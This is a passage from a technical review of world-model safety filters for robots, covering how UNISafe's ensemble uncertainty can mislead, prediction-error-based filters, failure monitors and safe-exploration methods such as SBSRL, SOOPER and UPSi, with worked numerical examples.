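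All three experiments also come from the group that built LatentSafe, and both manipulation tasks involve pulling a block from a stack with the same make of arm. In a 2026 comparison, *When World Models Lie* reports that ensemble uncertainty can stay low even when the predictions are wrong. The robot hand's 13.3 hours come closer to testing unplanned failures, because nobody scripted the drops, but its filter had no uncertainty estimate.

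## When does the uncertainty estimate mislead?

UNISafe's filter misses a hazard when the world model's prediction is false but disagreement within the ensemble stays low. It also blocks safe actions when disagreement is high where nothing is dangerous, so the robot may never finish its task.

### Rollouts that drift back to familiar states

In the driving example of Seo and colleagues, the imagined car jumped from the purple rectangle to ordinary road. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) found similar behaviour in the recurrent state-space model, a common type of world model whose latent state includes a memory of earlier images.

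Ensembles first proved useful with models that predict physical quantities such as joint angles and speeds. When such a model starts from an unfamiliar state, its errors usually compound, its predictions become erratic and the ensemble members disagree. Berger and colleagues argue that later methods, including UNISafe, apply this reasoning to latent states without careful analysis.

They tested it on four simulated control tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a cheetah-like runner, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker move forward. For each task they trained five agents for a million steps each, along with ensembles of five networks that predict the next latent state. They then used the world model to predict rollouts of 50 steps, giving it camera images for only the first three. They ran the same actions in a simulator to get the true body positions.

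For three of the tasks, the researchers also designed starting states that the agents had rarely encountered: the cheetah tripping over its front leg, the hopper in free fall and the walker lying on its back. From these starts, the ensemble members disagreed strongly at first. Their disagreement soon fell to about the level seen from familiar starts, but the errors in predicted body position remained much larger. In plots of the latent states, the rollouts bent towards the region that held most of the training data. In effect, the model predicted that the tripping cheetah would return to its usual stride, and the ensemble members agreed because the data covered that stride well.

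The predicted reward in the imagined rollouts was also higher than the reward the simulator gave for the same actions. Berger and colleagues attribute this to familiar states often being the well-rewarded ones. A safety filter could have the same problem. In the Jenga data, 630 of the 720 recorded runs ended without a collapse, so a world model that drifts towards familiar states would mostly drift towards standing towers.

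Some of the evidence for the drift is visual, from two-dimensional projections of latent states with 230 or more dimensions, and Berger and colleagues leave a formal analysis of the cause to later work. Their contrast with physical models is also weaker than it looks, because they chose the most uncertain of many random rollouts as the physical model's unfamiliar case, so it was bound to look uncertain. For the latent models, they chose unfamiliar starts by posture. Some of the position error may also come from the network that converts latent states into body positions, which was also trained on few examples of walkers on their backs.

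In the version for an August 2026 conference, Berger and colleagues state more narrowly that disagreement captures local uncertainty but does not reliably reflect the error that builds up over a long rollout. This narrower result is more favorable to UNISafe because its safety value preserves even a warning that lasts a single step.

Slowly growing errors are harder to catch. Suppose a world model underestimates a car's speed by 2%. At 1 m/s and 20 steps per second, each prediction is off by only 1 mm, but after 50 steps the car is 5 cm from its predicted position. Ensemble members trained on the same data would probably share the error, so no single step would look suspicious.

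New images correct such drift only if the encoder processes them correctly. Berger and colleagues also tested one-step predictions from latent states that the encoder had updated with a new image at every step. The predictions were accurate from familiar starts, but from unfamiliar starts the error grew about as much as without images.

*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) describes a clear case of a misleading uncertainty estimate. When a world model receives an image of a maze it has never seen, its reconstruction may put the agent and the goal in the right places but show the walls of a maze from its training data. An ensemble that uses the same latent state then receives a familiar maze as input and has no information that the real walls are elsewhere.

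Hansen and Wang are nevertheless more optimistic about detecting false predictions. They trained a large world model on 200 simulated tasks and argue that its false predictions occur mostly where data are sparse, and that signals that take little computation can reveal them there. The first signal measures how far a predicted latent state moves when it is decoded into an image and encoded again. The second measures how much a prediction keeps changing in the last stages of its computation, and the third measures how much repeated predictions differ when the random noise changes. On 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames, all three signals rose with the prediction error.

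Both findings can be true, because Hansen and Wang's sequences came from the training tasks, while Berger and colleagues started from deliberately unfamiliar postures and looked at longer rollouts. The models also differ, and Berger and colleagues attribute the drift to the design of recurrent state-space models. Neither study covers scenes that look familiar but have changed physics.

### Familiar images, different physics

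In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car and then added a slippery patch on which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. In the run they describe, UNISafe's uncertainty score hardly changed when the car entered the patch, and it stayed below its threshold until the car hit an obstacle. A map of the score over positions and headings showed no noticeable difference between the patch and the ground around it.

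Any score that depends only on the latent state and the proposed action does not use the outcome, so it cannot distinguish dry from slippery ground when the state and action are the same. A latent state with a memory of recent images could become unfamiliar after an unexpectedly large movement, but in this test the effect was too small to raise an alarm.

ACoFi, the filter that raises its threshold when its safety values prove too optimistic, did not react in time either. Its error score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the patch. The score compares the critic's values with one another, and the critic had learned all of them at the lower speed.

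The extra speed changes which states are safe. At the same turning rate, the minimum turning radius of Seo and colleagues' car would grow from 0.8 m to 1.2 m, so the faster car would have to start turning 0.4 m earlier to avoid a wide obstacle straight ahead.

Seo and colleagues designed the UNISafe filter on the assumption that no unknown disturbances appear while the robot operates, so it was not designed for the wet patch. But a kitchen robot will eventually encounter a wet floor.

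### Measuring the prediction error

Cao and Bansal propose to measure how wrong the world model has recently been. Their filter repeats four steps:

1. After each action, encode the new images as a latent state z and compute its distance from the predicted latent state ẑ, e = ‖z − ẑ‖.
2. Convert the recent distances into a radius q by adaptive conformal inference, the method that ACoFi uses to adjust its threshold.
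3. Predict the next latent state for the task policy's proposed action.
4. Search all latent states within the radius of this prediction for the lowest safety value, and let the task policy act only if that value exceeds the switching threshold.

For example, suppose the predicted state has a safety value of 0.5 and the value falls by up to 0.2 per unit of distance. The worst value within a radius of 0.5 is 0.4, and within a radius of 2 it is 0.1. A filter that switches at 0.15 would allow the action in the first case and block it in the second. The filter therefore interferes little when predictions have been good and more when they have been poor.

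The radius has an upper limit, q_max, because latent states far from the prediction may not correspond to anything physical. The researchers set it with the same run-by-run conformal calibration that UNISafe uses for its uncertainty threshold. At the start of a run, the filter has no measured errors yet, so it uses q_max.

The measured distance rose sharply when the car entered the slippery patch. The radius grew, the worst-case safety value fell, and the fallback policy steered the car away from the obstacle.

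The method needs a few bad predictions before it becomes fully cautious. With the target and step size from the ACoFi example, 0.2 and 0.05, five consecutive prediction errors larger than the radius bring the working error rate to zero. The radius then jumps to q_max if it isn't already there. At 15 steps per second, these five steps take a third of a second. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their method is reactive in this sense.

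A wider search also only partly corrects the safety values. Even if it includes the car's true next state on the patch, the safety value of that state still comes from a critic trained on driving at normal speed, so it overestimates the car's room to turn. The lower values nearby may offset this error, but not necessarily by enough.

The measured error also combines ignorance and randomness, two sources of uncertainty that UNISafe was designed to separate. In one of the robot runs described below, the error spiked because a tomato bounced chaotically in a dustpan. The measured error also doesn't reveal mistakes that the encoder shares. If the encoder represents an unfamiliar maze as a familiar one, the prediction and the encoded image may contain the same wrong walls.

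### How much the bound allows

Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the actual prediction error is larger than the radius. There are two ways this can happen. The error can exceed the adaptive radius q, which happens in at most a share α of steps in the long run, plus an extra term for short runs. Or it can exceed the cap q_max, which calibration limits to a share α_traj of steps in most runs. Adding the two gives a limit for a run of T steps,

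α + α_traj + (max{α, 1 − α} + λ) / (λT),

which holds with a probability of at least 1 − α_cal. Here λ is the step size of the adaptation, and α_cal is the share of runs that may break the calibrated limit.

In their simulated arm experiment, α = 0.2, α_traj = 0.1, α_cal = 0.05 and λ = 0.05. For 100 steps, the last term is 0.17, as it was for ACoFi, so the limit is

0.2 + 0.1 + 0.17 = 0.47.

With a probability of at least 95%, at most 47 of 100 steps have an error outside the radius. For 1,000 steps, the limit falls to about 32%, and it never falls below 30%. Counting only the excess errors, as for ACoFi, lowers the limit for 100 steps to about 35 steps. On the real robot, the researchers used α_traj = α_cal = 0.25, which limits these errors to 62 of 100 steps with a probability of at least 75%.

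The theorem also requires the new run to be exchangeable with the calibration runs. A run with a slippery patch that was absent from every calibration run does not meet this condition, and the prediction error could exceed q_max at every step. The bound therefore applies to ordinary runs, and the evidence for the method under changed physics comes from the experiments. Cao and Bansal note that even in an ordinary setting, the filter's own interventions can break the assumption if the calibration runs contain no recovery actions.

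A step within the radius isn't necessarily safe either. The theorem covers the size of the prediction error, and the safety values inside the radius can still be wrong. Cao and Bansal don't claim a formal guarantee of safety.

### A vase and a tomato

In their second simulated task, a robot arm had to pick up a globe and place it on a shelf without toppling a vase. They trained the world model on 3,000 scripted runs, 1,286 of which failed. The task policy had learned to imitate 600 runs.

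With no added disturbance, their filter had the fewest failures and a success rate similar to the others. They then disturbed the world model by doubling or halving the length of a time step, or by supplying images that were two or four steps old. Under these disturbances, their filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than LatentSafe and ACoFi, but UNISafe had the fewest failures.

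These disturbances suit a filter that measures prediction error, because they make the predictions wrong from early in the run. A hazard that causes no prediction error until the vase is falling would be a harder test.

A real robot arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, and a miss counted as a failure. The researchers replayed 20 failed and 20 successful throws in each of three conditions with each of four filters, 480 runs in total. In one condition, nothing changed from training. In another, the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan. In the third, the world model received images that were ten steps (two thirds of a second) old.

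All four filters prevented many of the failures when conditions were unchanged. With the forceful throw, LatentSafe and ACoFi prevented few, while UNISafe and the new filter both did well. With delayed images, the new filter still prevented a good number, and the best of the other three prevented half as many.

Of the two disturbances, the ensemble can detect a sudden jerk but not an old image. A jerk is an unfamiliar action, so the ensemble's members disagree. An old image looks like the training images, so the members agree even though the arm has since moved. Cao and Bansal's filter detects the mismatch because the predictions follow the current actions while the images lag behind.

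Each condition had only 20 failed throws, so the size of the advantage under delay is uncertain. A gap such as 12 prevented failures versus 6 could be partly luck. The actions were also recorded, as in the Jenga test of UNISafe, so they could not change in response to the filter.

Searching for the worst safety value takes time. A control step averaged 39.6 milliseconds with the new filter and between 17 and 18 with the others. The new filter is therefore fast enough for 15 steps per second, which allows 67 milliseconds per step, but not for 30, which allows only 33.

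### When caution stops the robot

UNISafe had a low failure rate in the shifted vase task but often did not complete it. In one run that Cao and Bansal plot, the uncertainty repeatedly crossed its threshold and triggered the fallback policy, until the arm stalled. They suspect that the ensemble disagrees more often in this task than in the driving task because the images and actions are more complex and the arm touches objects in more varied ways. The tomato replays could not reveal this problem because the recorded actions continue whatever the filter does.

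A modest rate of false alarms can block a task. Suppose it takes 20 steps to move the globe past the vase, and every alarm sends the arm back to the start. If each step has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, the arm completes the movement in 67% of attempts, but if the chance is 15%, it does so in only 4%.

The task policy is partly responsible for the unfinished episodes. Cao and Bansal's own filter also left more episodes unfinished under the shifts, and they note that the task policy had never learned to resume after an intervention. However, UNISafe also left many episodes unfinished outside their implementation, in Seo and colleagues' own block simulation, when a diffusion policy controlled the arm.

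Movement can cause false alarms as well. Hansen and Wang found that all three of their signals rose when the scene had a lot of motion. They correct for this by dividing each signal by the typical change in the latent state per step. Without the correction, a filter would tend to rate predictions for a fast task as less reliable than those for a slow one, even if the model predicted both equally well.

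### Safe actions that look like unsafe ones

Better uncertainty estimates can't prevent every needless refusal. In Mootz and colleagues' ball-and-block example, the world model discards the block's position, so the ensemble's disagreement is the same for the safe push and the dangerous one.

Mootz and colleagues propose a measure of how cautious a filter must be as a result. They group similar latent states and actions from labelled recordings into cells. Their measure, called the overlap, is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe one.

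Suppose 100 safe and 10 unsafe transitions fall into three cells. Cell A has 50 safe transitions and no unsafe ones, cell B has 30 safe and 1 unsafe, and cell C has 20 safe and 9 unsafe. The overlap is (30 + 20)/100 = 50%. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse both B and C to stop all ten unsafe transitions, so it also refuses half of the safe ones. If it may let one unsafe transition through, it can allow B and refuse only 20 safe ones. Stopping the last unsafe transition therefore means refusing 30 more safe transitions, compared with 20 for the first nine.

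This minimum applies only to filters that make one decision per cell. A trained classifier can separate transitions within a cell unless they have the same latent state and action.

The overlap depends on how the encoder was trained, and Mootz and colleagues compared three options in a visual navigation task. The first adds a safety classifier to a trained world model. The second, in which they include UNISafe, uses the safety labels when training the world model. The third trains a separate encoder on the safety labels alone and leaves the world model unchanged. At the same permitted rate of missed hazards, the separate encoder had the lowest overlap, refused the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals. A separate encoder can keep details that the world model discards, but it can't recover anything the camera did not record.

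### Avoid the unfamiliar, or enter it carefully?

UNISafe treats an unfamiliar transition as a failure. Cao and Bansal's filter lets the robot enter unfamiliar regions and becomes more cautious if the predictions turn out to be wrong there.

The argument for avoidance is that some failures happen too quickly for the robot to react. A filter that learns from prediction errors has to let at least one action go wrong before it responds, and with a glass of acid, one such action may be enough to cause a failure. The fallback policy is also least reliable where it has no data, so a robot that detects a problem in an unfamiliar situation may be unable to get out of it. UNISafe's results in the vase task support avoidance, since it had the fewest failures when the conditions changed.

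Cao and Bansal counter that avoiding unfamiliar states can prevent recovery. When a shift in conditions makes much of the task look unfamiliar, UNISafe keeps handing control to the fallback policy and the robot gets stuck. With their own filter, the safety value can rise again after the arm has moved away from the vase, and the task policy then continues. They accept some incompletions because failures are irreversible and incompletions leave everything intact, but the same reasoning also supports UNISafe. The slippery patch supports their side better. The car's states were familiar by every measure the ensemble had, so a rule to stay in familiar states did not protect the car.

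Much depends on how often the robot can turn back in time. Suppose a needless refusal costs 1 and a failure costs 20. Without any ability to react, entering an unfamiliar region is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below 1/20, or 5%. Now suppose the filter notices 80% of developing failures early enough to retreat, and a retreat costs as much as a refusal. The expected cost of entering is then

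p × (0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 1) = 4.8p,

where p is the chance that a failure starts to develop. Entering is worthwhile up to p = 1/4.8, or about 21%. If the filter notices only 20% in time, the limit falls back to about 6%.

Careful entry is better suited to slow hazards, such as a tower that begins to lean well before it falls, and avoidance to hazards that give no warning. A filter can both measure prediction errors and check for unfamiliar actions, so a designer could combine the two approaches and refuse only the unfamiliar actions that leave no time to react. Cao and Bansal compare their filter with UNISafe but do not test such a combination.

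### Monitors that only raise an alarm

Some systems detect failures without trying to prevent them. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which Seo and colleagues cite, presents FAIL-Detect, a system for robots that learned a task by imitation. It trains only on successful runs and treats departures from them as possible failures. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses a world model to detect failures in two-armed robots.

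Adding a monitor to a robot is easier than adding a safety filter because a monitor doesn't need a fallback policy. A monitor can also catch problems that a filter misses. For example, a filter would classify an arm that has stopped moving as safe, but a monitor that tracks progress could report it. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia et al., 2024) describes monitoring both the consistency and the progress of a policy.

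But an alarm doesn't specify what the robot should do. If a person needs two seconds to take over and the alarm comes half a second before the tower falls, the warning is useless. A filter's safety value accounts for whether the fallback policy can still prevent the failure, so the filter can switch to that policy in time, provided the world model is right. This is the main thing a filter adds to a monitor, and it is why Seo and colleagues consider detection alone insufficient.

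*MEND* (2026) detects suspicious predictions and can also correct them. It works with world models whose latent state is a grid, with each element describing one patch of the scene. A detector scores the predicted state, and a second component finds the suspicious patches. The system then either moves those patches towards valid latent states and leaves the others unchanged, or records the prediction to retrain the world model later.

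The first option is risky for a safety filter because a valid latent state can still be the wrong one, as when the imagined car landed on ordinary road. A correction that makes a prediction look more familiar could hide the same kind of error that Berger and colleagues found.

Seo and colleagues want to add a monitor to their filter that detects when the whole system has become unreliable, and they suggest that it could use UNISafe's own uncertainty score. That score would help when the robot ends up somewhere unfamiliar, but on the slippery patch it stayed low until the collision. To catch failures like that one, the monitor would need a different signal, such as the measured prediction error.

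## Can the agent keep learning without causing new failures?

The filters described so far learn from a fixed set of recordings. To improve further, a robot needs data from situations the recordings lack, because only new data reduce epistemic uncertainty. But UNISafe treats those situations as failures. Suppose the recorded Jenga pulls use between 1 and 3 newtons of force, and a stuck block needs 5. The ensemble's predictions disagree about a 5-newton pull, so the filter blocks it. The robot therefore never records such a pull, and the disagreement doesn't shrink no matter how long the robot works.

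Recovery RL avoids this problem by updating its critic while the robot works, though this means allowing some failures. The agent can instead move into unfamiliar territory in steps small enough that earlier measurements can show the next one is safe.

### Growing a safe set from a known start

Suppose a robot on a straight line measures a safety margin of 1 at its starting point, and its designers know that the margin changes by at most 0.5 per metre. At a distance of x metres, the margin is then at least 1 − 0.5x, which stays positive up to 2 m. The designers can therefore certify 2 m in each direction from a single measurement, before the robot moves.

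New measurements extend this region. Suppose the margin actually falls by 0.25 per metre to the right, so that failure begins at 4 m. The robot drives almost to the 2 m mark and measures a margin of about 0.5, which certifies another 1 m as safe. Near the 3 m mark it measures about 0.25, which certifies another 0.5 m. Each move halves the distance to the true boundary, and the robot never crosses it.

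The calculation is valid only if the margin falls by no more than 0.5 per metre. If it can fall by 1 per metre, failure may begin 1 m from the start, where the calculation still gives a margin of 0.5. If a measurement can be off by 0.2, the robot has to assume a margin of 0.8 and can certify only 1.6 m. The robot also cannot reach a second safe area behind an unsafe stretch, because the certified region has to be continuous.

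A Gaussian process is a more flexible way to draw conclusions from nearby measurements. It predicts a mean and a standard deviation for every input, using a function called the kernel to set how strongly the values at two inputs are related. If the standard deviation is 1 before any data arrive, one exact measurement reduces it to √(1 − k²) at an input whose correlation with the measured one is k. With the common choice k = exp(−x²/2), where x is the distance in metres, the standard deviation is 0.47 half a metre away and 0.99 at 2 m. An ensemble's disagreement has a similar purpose, but a Gaussian process has a formula for the standard deviation, and if its assumptions hold, one can prove that the truth lies within a certain number of standard deviations of the mean.

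SafeOpt (Sui and colleagues, 2015) uses this to tune a system's settings by trial. It starts from settings known to be safe, computes a lower limit on the margin at each, and applies a slope limit, as in the example, to find neighbouring settings that must also be safe. It then tries a setting that might perform well or one that might enlarge the safe set. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) count this kind of tuning among the canonical approaches with proofs of safety and mention several real-world successes. They add that it is limited to a few parameters and typically ignores how one action changes the state in which the next is taken.

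A moving robot also has to be able to get back from wherever it goes. Fisac and colleagues' safety framework therefore combines Gaussian processes with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. The Gaussian process learns how far the robot's real motion departs from a simple model. The reachability calculation finds the states from which the robot can stay safe under the worst departure consistent with the data.

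The car from the first section drives at 10 m/s and should brake at 5 m/s². Suppose its brakes might be weaker than specified by up to 1 m/s². The car then has to assume 4 m/s² and start braking 12.5 m before the wall. Once braking tests have shown that the loss is at most 0.2 m/s², the car can start braking about 10.4 m before the wall, so the safe set has grown by about 2 m. The car can run all of these tests far from the wall because the wall's position is known and only the brakes are uncertain.

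### Safe under every sampled model

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) replaces the worst case with a finite number of samples. Its method, SBSRL, draws M complete versions of the dynamics from a Gaussian process. Before each episode, it looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward among those whose expected total cost stays within a budget under every version.

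Suppose a car brakes at 4, 4.8 and 5 m/s² in three samples, with a cost of 1 for a crash and a budget near zero. A policy that starts to brake 11 m before the wall stops in time in the second and third samples but crashes in the first, where it needs 12.5 m. SBSRL rejects this policy, although the car would stop in time at the average braking rate. Later, data show that the brakes deliver at least 4.7 m/s². SBSRL moves the samples that are now implausible to the edge of the plausible range instead of discarding them. The first sample therefore becomes 4.7 m/s², with a stopping distance of 10.6 m, and the policy passes.

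The safety theorem needs one sample that is close to the true dynamics f*. If some sample f differs from f* by at most ζ in every predicted quantity, the expected total costs J under the two differ by at most

Δ = ζ √d · T² · C / σ,

where d is the number of quantities in the state, T the number of steps in an episode, C the largest possible cost per step and σ the standard deviation of the noise. SBSRL therefore subtracts Δ from the budget D before it checks the samples. For any policy π that passes,

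J(π, f*) ≤ J(π, f) + Δ ≤ (D − Δ) + Δ = D.

This holds for all episodes together with probability at least 1 − 2δ. One δ covers the chance that no sample is close enough, and the other covers the chance that the Gaussian process's error limits are wrong. The proof assumes that the true dynamics lie within a known distance of a prior model, that the noise is Gaussian, and that at least one policy is safe under every version of the dynamics that the prior model allows. It does not need exchangeability, which an agent breaks whenever it changes its behaviour.

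The numbers in the theorem are demanding. With d = 4, T = 100, C = 1 and σ = 0.1, an error of only ζ = 0.0001 gives Δ = 20, a fifth of the largest cost an episode can have. A smaller ζ requires more samples. The theorem asks for

M ≥ log δ / log(1 − exp(−d(B²/2 + φ))),

where B limits how far the true dynamics can depart from the prior model and φ grows as ζ shrinks. For d = 4, B = 2 and δ = 0.05, this is about 8,900 samples even if φ is zero, and nearly 490,000 if φ is 1. Vignola and colleagues used 30. They describe the formula as a conservative worst case and report that far fewer samples are enough in practice.

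SBSRL also treats exploration as a constraint. Each policy must pass through states and actions whose predicted uncertainty adds up to at least a set amount. If the most rewarding safe policy does so, the constraint does not affect the choice of policy. If no safe policy does, the agent has little left to learn from safe behaviour, and exploration stops. A second theorem shows that exploration stops after a finite number of episodes, and that the final policy is nearly as good as the best one the agent could have reached through a continuous series of safe policies. As with the robot on the line, the theorem does not cover safe policies that the agent could reach only by passing through unsafe ones.

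In two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart, SBSRL stayed within its budget in every episode over five training runs. A version that checked only the average prediction exceeded the budget in both tasks. For these main results, Vignola and colleagues drew a fresh random outcome at every step, which their theorem does not cover. In a separate comparison, the sampling scheme the theorem covers also produced no violations.

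The computation needed to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of data points. For a real remote-controlled race car, Vignola and colleagues therefore used five neural networks instead, and they state that the theorems do not carry over to this version. They first trained it on 25,000 recorded steps from a safe but suboptimal policy. Over 75 further episodes, repeated three times, the car earned more reward than the earlier policy and kept the kinetic energy it lost in collisions with tyres within a limit that allowed light contact. "Safe" in this experiment thus means few hard collisions on average. Li and colleagues object to this kind of average constraint, and Vignola and colleagues list constraints on individual states as future work.

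### Starting from a cautious policy

SBSRL has to find a policy that is safe from beginning to end. Wendl and colleagues let the agent try a riskier one, as long as a cautious policy can still take over. Their method, SOOPER, gets the cautious policy from a simulator or from earlier recordings. At step t it lets the learning policy act only if

cost so far + γᵗ Q(s, a) < D,

where D is the budget and Q is a pessimistic estimate of the cost if the agent takes action a and the cautious policy controls every step after it. The estimate is pessimistic because it adds a multiple of the model's uncertainty to the cost of each predicted step.

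Suppose the budget is 10, the agent has used 4, and γᵗ is 0.5. If Q is 8, the sum is 4 + 0.5 × 8 = 8, which is within the budget, so the action goes ahead. If the action leads through poorly known states and uncertainty raises Q to 14, the sum is 4 + 0.5 × 14 = 11, and the cautious policy takes over. As data accumulate, the uncertainty shrinks and Q falls, so the same action may pass in a later episode, and the safe set grows without anyone having to compute it explicitly.

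The agent trains on imagined rollouts that end as soon as the rule would switch to the cautious policy. The agent then receives the reward the cautious policy would earn in the worst plausible case, so it learns to keep control where it can do better than the cautious policy. A bonus for uncertain states encourages it to collect informative data.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. They also prove an upper bound on the cumulative regret, which is the total reward lost over N episodes compared with the best safe policy. The bound grows roughly like √N, multiplied by a factor that depends on how complicated the dynamics are. Ignoring that factor, going from 100 to 10,000 episodes multiplies the bound on the total loss by 10, so the bound on the average loss per episode falls to a tenth. Earlier methods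 often spent their first episodes purely on exploration, and their theorems covered only the final policy.

The proof requires the cautious policy to respect the budget under every plausible version of the dynamics. In every state, its expected cost must also be no higher than that of the best safe policy. These conditions are demanding, and a fallback policy learned from a few failures may not come close to meeting them, as the violations under Recovery RL's recovery policy showed.

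Pessimism at the level the theorem requires would also be extreme. The multiplier for the uncertainty is

λ = C · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √d) · β/σ,

where β is the number of standard deviations that the error limits span, and C is at least as large as the highest cost per step. With C = 1, γ = 0.99, d = 4, β = 2 and σ = 0.1, λ is 5,940. An uncertainty of 0.001 in one early step would then add about 6 to the predicted cost, when the largest possible discounted cost of a whole run is 100.

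In experiments with ensembles of neural networks, SOOPER did better than these numbers would lead us to expect. Wendl and colleagues trained the cautious policy under altered dynamics in five simulated tasks, then let SOOPER continue under the true dynamics. SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout training in all five tasks, and on each task no other method that stayed within the budget clearly outperformed it. It also stayed within the budget when it balanced a pole using three small greyscale images, a task somewhat closer to the Jenga arm's. Over five repetitions on a real race car that had to get past three tyres, SOOPER roughly doubled the cautious policy's reward without exceeding the cost limit.

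### Planning inside the familiar region

An expected cost within budget still allows an occasional crash. Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, aim to keep every predicted state within the constraints. Their filter, UPSi, takes the learning policy's proposed action and searches for a plan of N steps that begins as close to it as possible. The plan has to meet three conditions:

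1. Every state that the system might pass through satisfies the constraints.
2. Every state and action on the way belongs to the certain set, where the model is reliable.
3. The plan ends in the terminal set, where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely.

The robot carries out the first action of the plan, and the filter then plans again.

To decide what is reliable, UPSi compares the noise variance predicted by an ensemble with the variance of the members' mean predictions. For a single predicted quantity, the score is

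G = noise / (noise + disagreement).

If the noise variance is 1, G is 0.8 when the disagreement is 0.25 and 0.2 when it is 4. With a threshold of 0.7, only the first prediction belongs to the certain set. As with UNISafe's divergence, a given disagreement counts for less where outcomes are noisy. In a nearly noiseless system, though, even a tiny disagreement pushes G towards zero.

Because noise and model errors add up over a plan, UPSi surrounds the predicted path with a tube that usually widens with each step. The whole tube has to meet the conditions. For example, if a drone must stay at least 1 m from a wall and the tube extends 0.3 m to each side, the predicted path has to stay at least 1.3 m away.

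As the robot learns, new data enlarge the certain set and successful plans enlarge the terminal set. For example, suppose a controller can hold a drone safely anywhere within 1 m of its starting point. If UPSi finds a reliable plan that leads from 1.5 m away back into this area, the states along the plan are also safe, and later plans may end in those states.

Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that the tube contains every state the real system can reach. The proof assumes that, inside the certain set, the ensemble's average prediction is correct and its noise estimates are not too low. It also requires known limits on how sharply the dynamics and noise can change. Assuming that the average prediction is correct is close to assuming what the filter is supposed to establish, because G would also be high where the ensemble's members make the same wrong prediction. UPSi's models at least predict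 physical quantities such as angles and speeds, and disagreement is a better warning of error for these than for the latent states that Berger and colleagues studied.

In a test with a pole on a cart, the tubes contained all 100,000 simulated runs, but the researchers assumed that the required limits were known and the model was reliable. For the learning experiments, they used a simpler tube, left out the correction that keeps the whole tube inside the certain set, and let the plan break constraints, with a penalty, when no valid plan existed. They acknowledge that these simplifications break the formal guarantees.

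UPSi caused fewer violations than XMPSC, an earlier ensemble-based filter with no certainty condition, in eight training runs each on a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a simulated drone. It earned about as much reward as an agent without a filter. Its advantage over XMPSC was larger on the cart and the drone. Frauenknecht and colleagues think this is because planners exploit model errors more easily when the state has more dimensions. UPSi has not yet run on a real robot, and solving its planning problem is still slow.

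### If the constraint is learned too

In all three theorems, the designer supplies the constraint and the agent learns only the dynamics.

| Method | Given in advance | What the theorem covers | What the experiments changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBSRL | Cost function, prior model that admits a safe policy | Expected cost in every episode | Far fewer samples; learned cost estimates and neural networks on the race car |
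| SOOPER | Cost function, cautious policy | Expected cost in every episode | Neural networks, learned cost function |
| UPSi | Constraint set, safe starting controller | Tube contains all reachable states | Simplified tube, constraints that can give way |

If a team replaces the given cost with one learned from failures, the proof still holds, but its bound applies to the learned cost. If the learned cost is too low by at most e per step, the true expected cost of a T-step episode can exceed the budget by up to eT. With e = 0.01 and T = 100, the excess is at most 1, and the team can lower the budget by 1 to compensate.

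This remedy fails if the recordings lack a whole kind of failure. In the driving example of Seo and colleagues, a learned cost might be 0 inside the purple rectangle, where the true cost is 1. The error e is then 1, its maximum, and no useful budget remains. A more accurate dynamics model doesn't help, because it can predict exactly how the car will drive into the rectangle without identifying that as a failure. UPSi has the same weakness. Its tube would still contain every reachable state, but some of those states could be failures that the learned constraint set wrongly includes.

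Exploration makes the problem worse. SBSRL requires the agent to visit uncertain states and SOOPER rewards it for doing so, so both draw it towards places with few recordings. This is reasonable when the constraint is known, because the agent can tell which of those places are forbidden. But when the constraint is learned, those places are also where unrecorded failures are most likely. Pessimism about the dynamics holds the agent back at first, but fades as the agent learns how the car moves near the rectangle. The agent then has no reason to stop, because the learned cost is 0.

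SafeOpt shows that an agent can sometimes learn the constraint without failing. It measures a safety margin at every setting it tries, and the margin shrinks as the settings get closer to the boundary. The thermal camera in Kim and colleagues' wax task can measure such a margin. If the wax is at 60 °C, fails above 72 °C and warms by at most 2 °C per second, the robot has at least six seconds before the wax fails, and it can work this out without having overheated any wax.

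Labels of "safe" and "failed" give no such warning. In the earlier example, recorded towers stood at a lean of 5° and had fallen at 60°. If the arm tilts a tower to 10° and it stays up, the labels don't show whether it would fall at 11°. An agent that learns only from such labels has to stop at an arbitrary point or find the boundary by crossing it. A sensor that measures how close the tower is to tipping would therefore help the agent explore safely more than a larger collection of safe images would.

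### Fewer failures on a real robot

If failures are tolerable, a robot can allow some and try to keep them rare. Shithil and Liu take this approach with SEVI, the USB-inserting robot whose recovery policy also takes over when the critic has too little evidence. Pressing too hard or entering a protected area of the motherboard counts as an unsafe event.

This estimate comes from evidential regression. For each state and action, the critic outputs four numbers: m, ν, α and β. Converting m to a probability gives the predicted risk, and ν is the evidence count. The other two, α and β, describe the noise in the risk estimate, which has an expected variance of β/(α − 1). Dividing this variance by ν gives the epistemic uncertainty, just as dividing the variance of a single measurement by the number of measurements gives the variance of their average.

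For the USB task, the recovery policy takes over when the risk reaches 0.65 or the uncertainty reaches 0.45. An action with a predicted risk of 0.2 is well below the risk threshold. If the expected noise variance is 0.3 and ν is 3, the uncertainty is 0.1 and the action goes ahead. If ν is only 0.5, the uncertainty is 0.6 and the recovery policy takes over.

To keep the network from claiming evidence it doesn't have, training adds a penalty proportional to

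|error| × (2ν + α).

With α = 3, an error of 2 incurs a penalty of 46 if ν is 10 but only 10 if ν is 1, so a wrong prediction incurs a smaller penalty when the network assigns it little evidence. However, training can apply this penalty only to recorded transitions. The penalty doesn't directly lower ν for actions unlike any in the recordings, so whether ν is low for those actions depends on how the network extrapolates.

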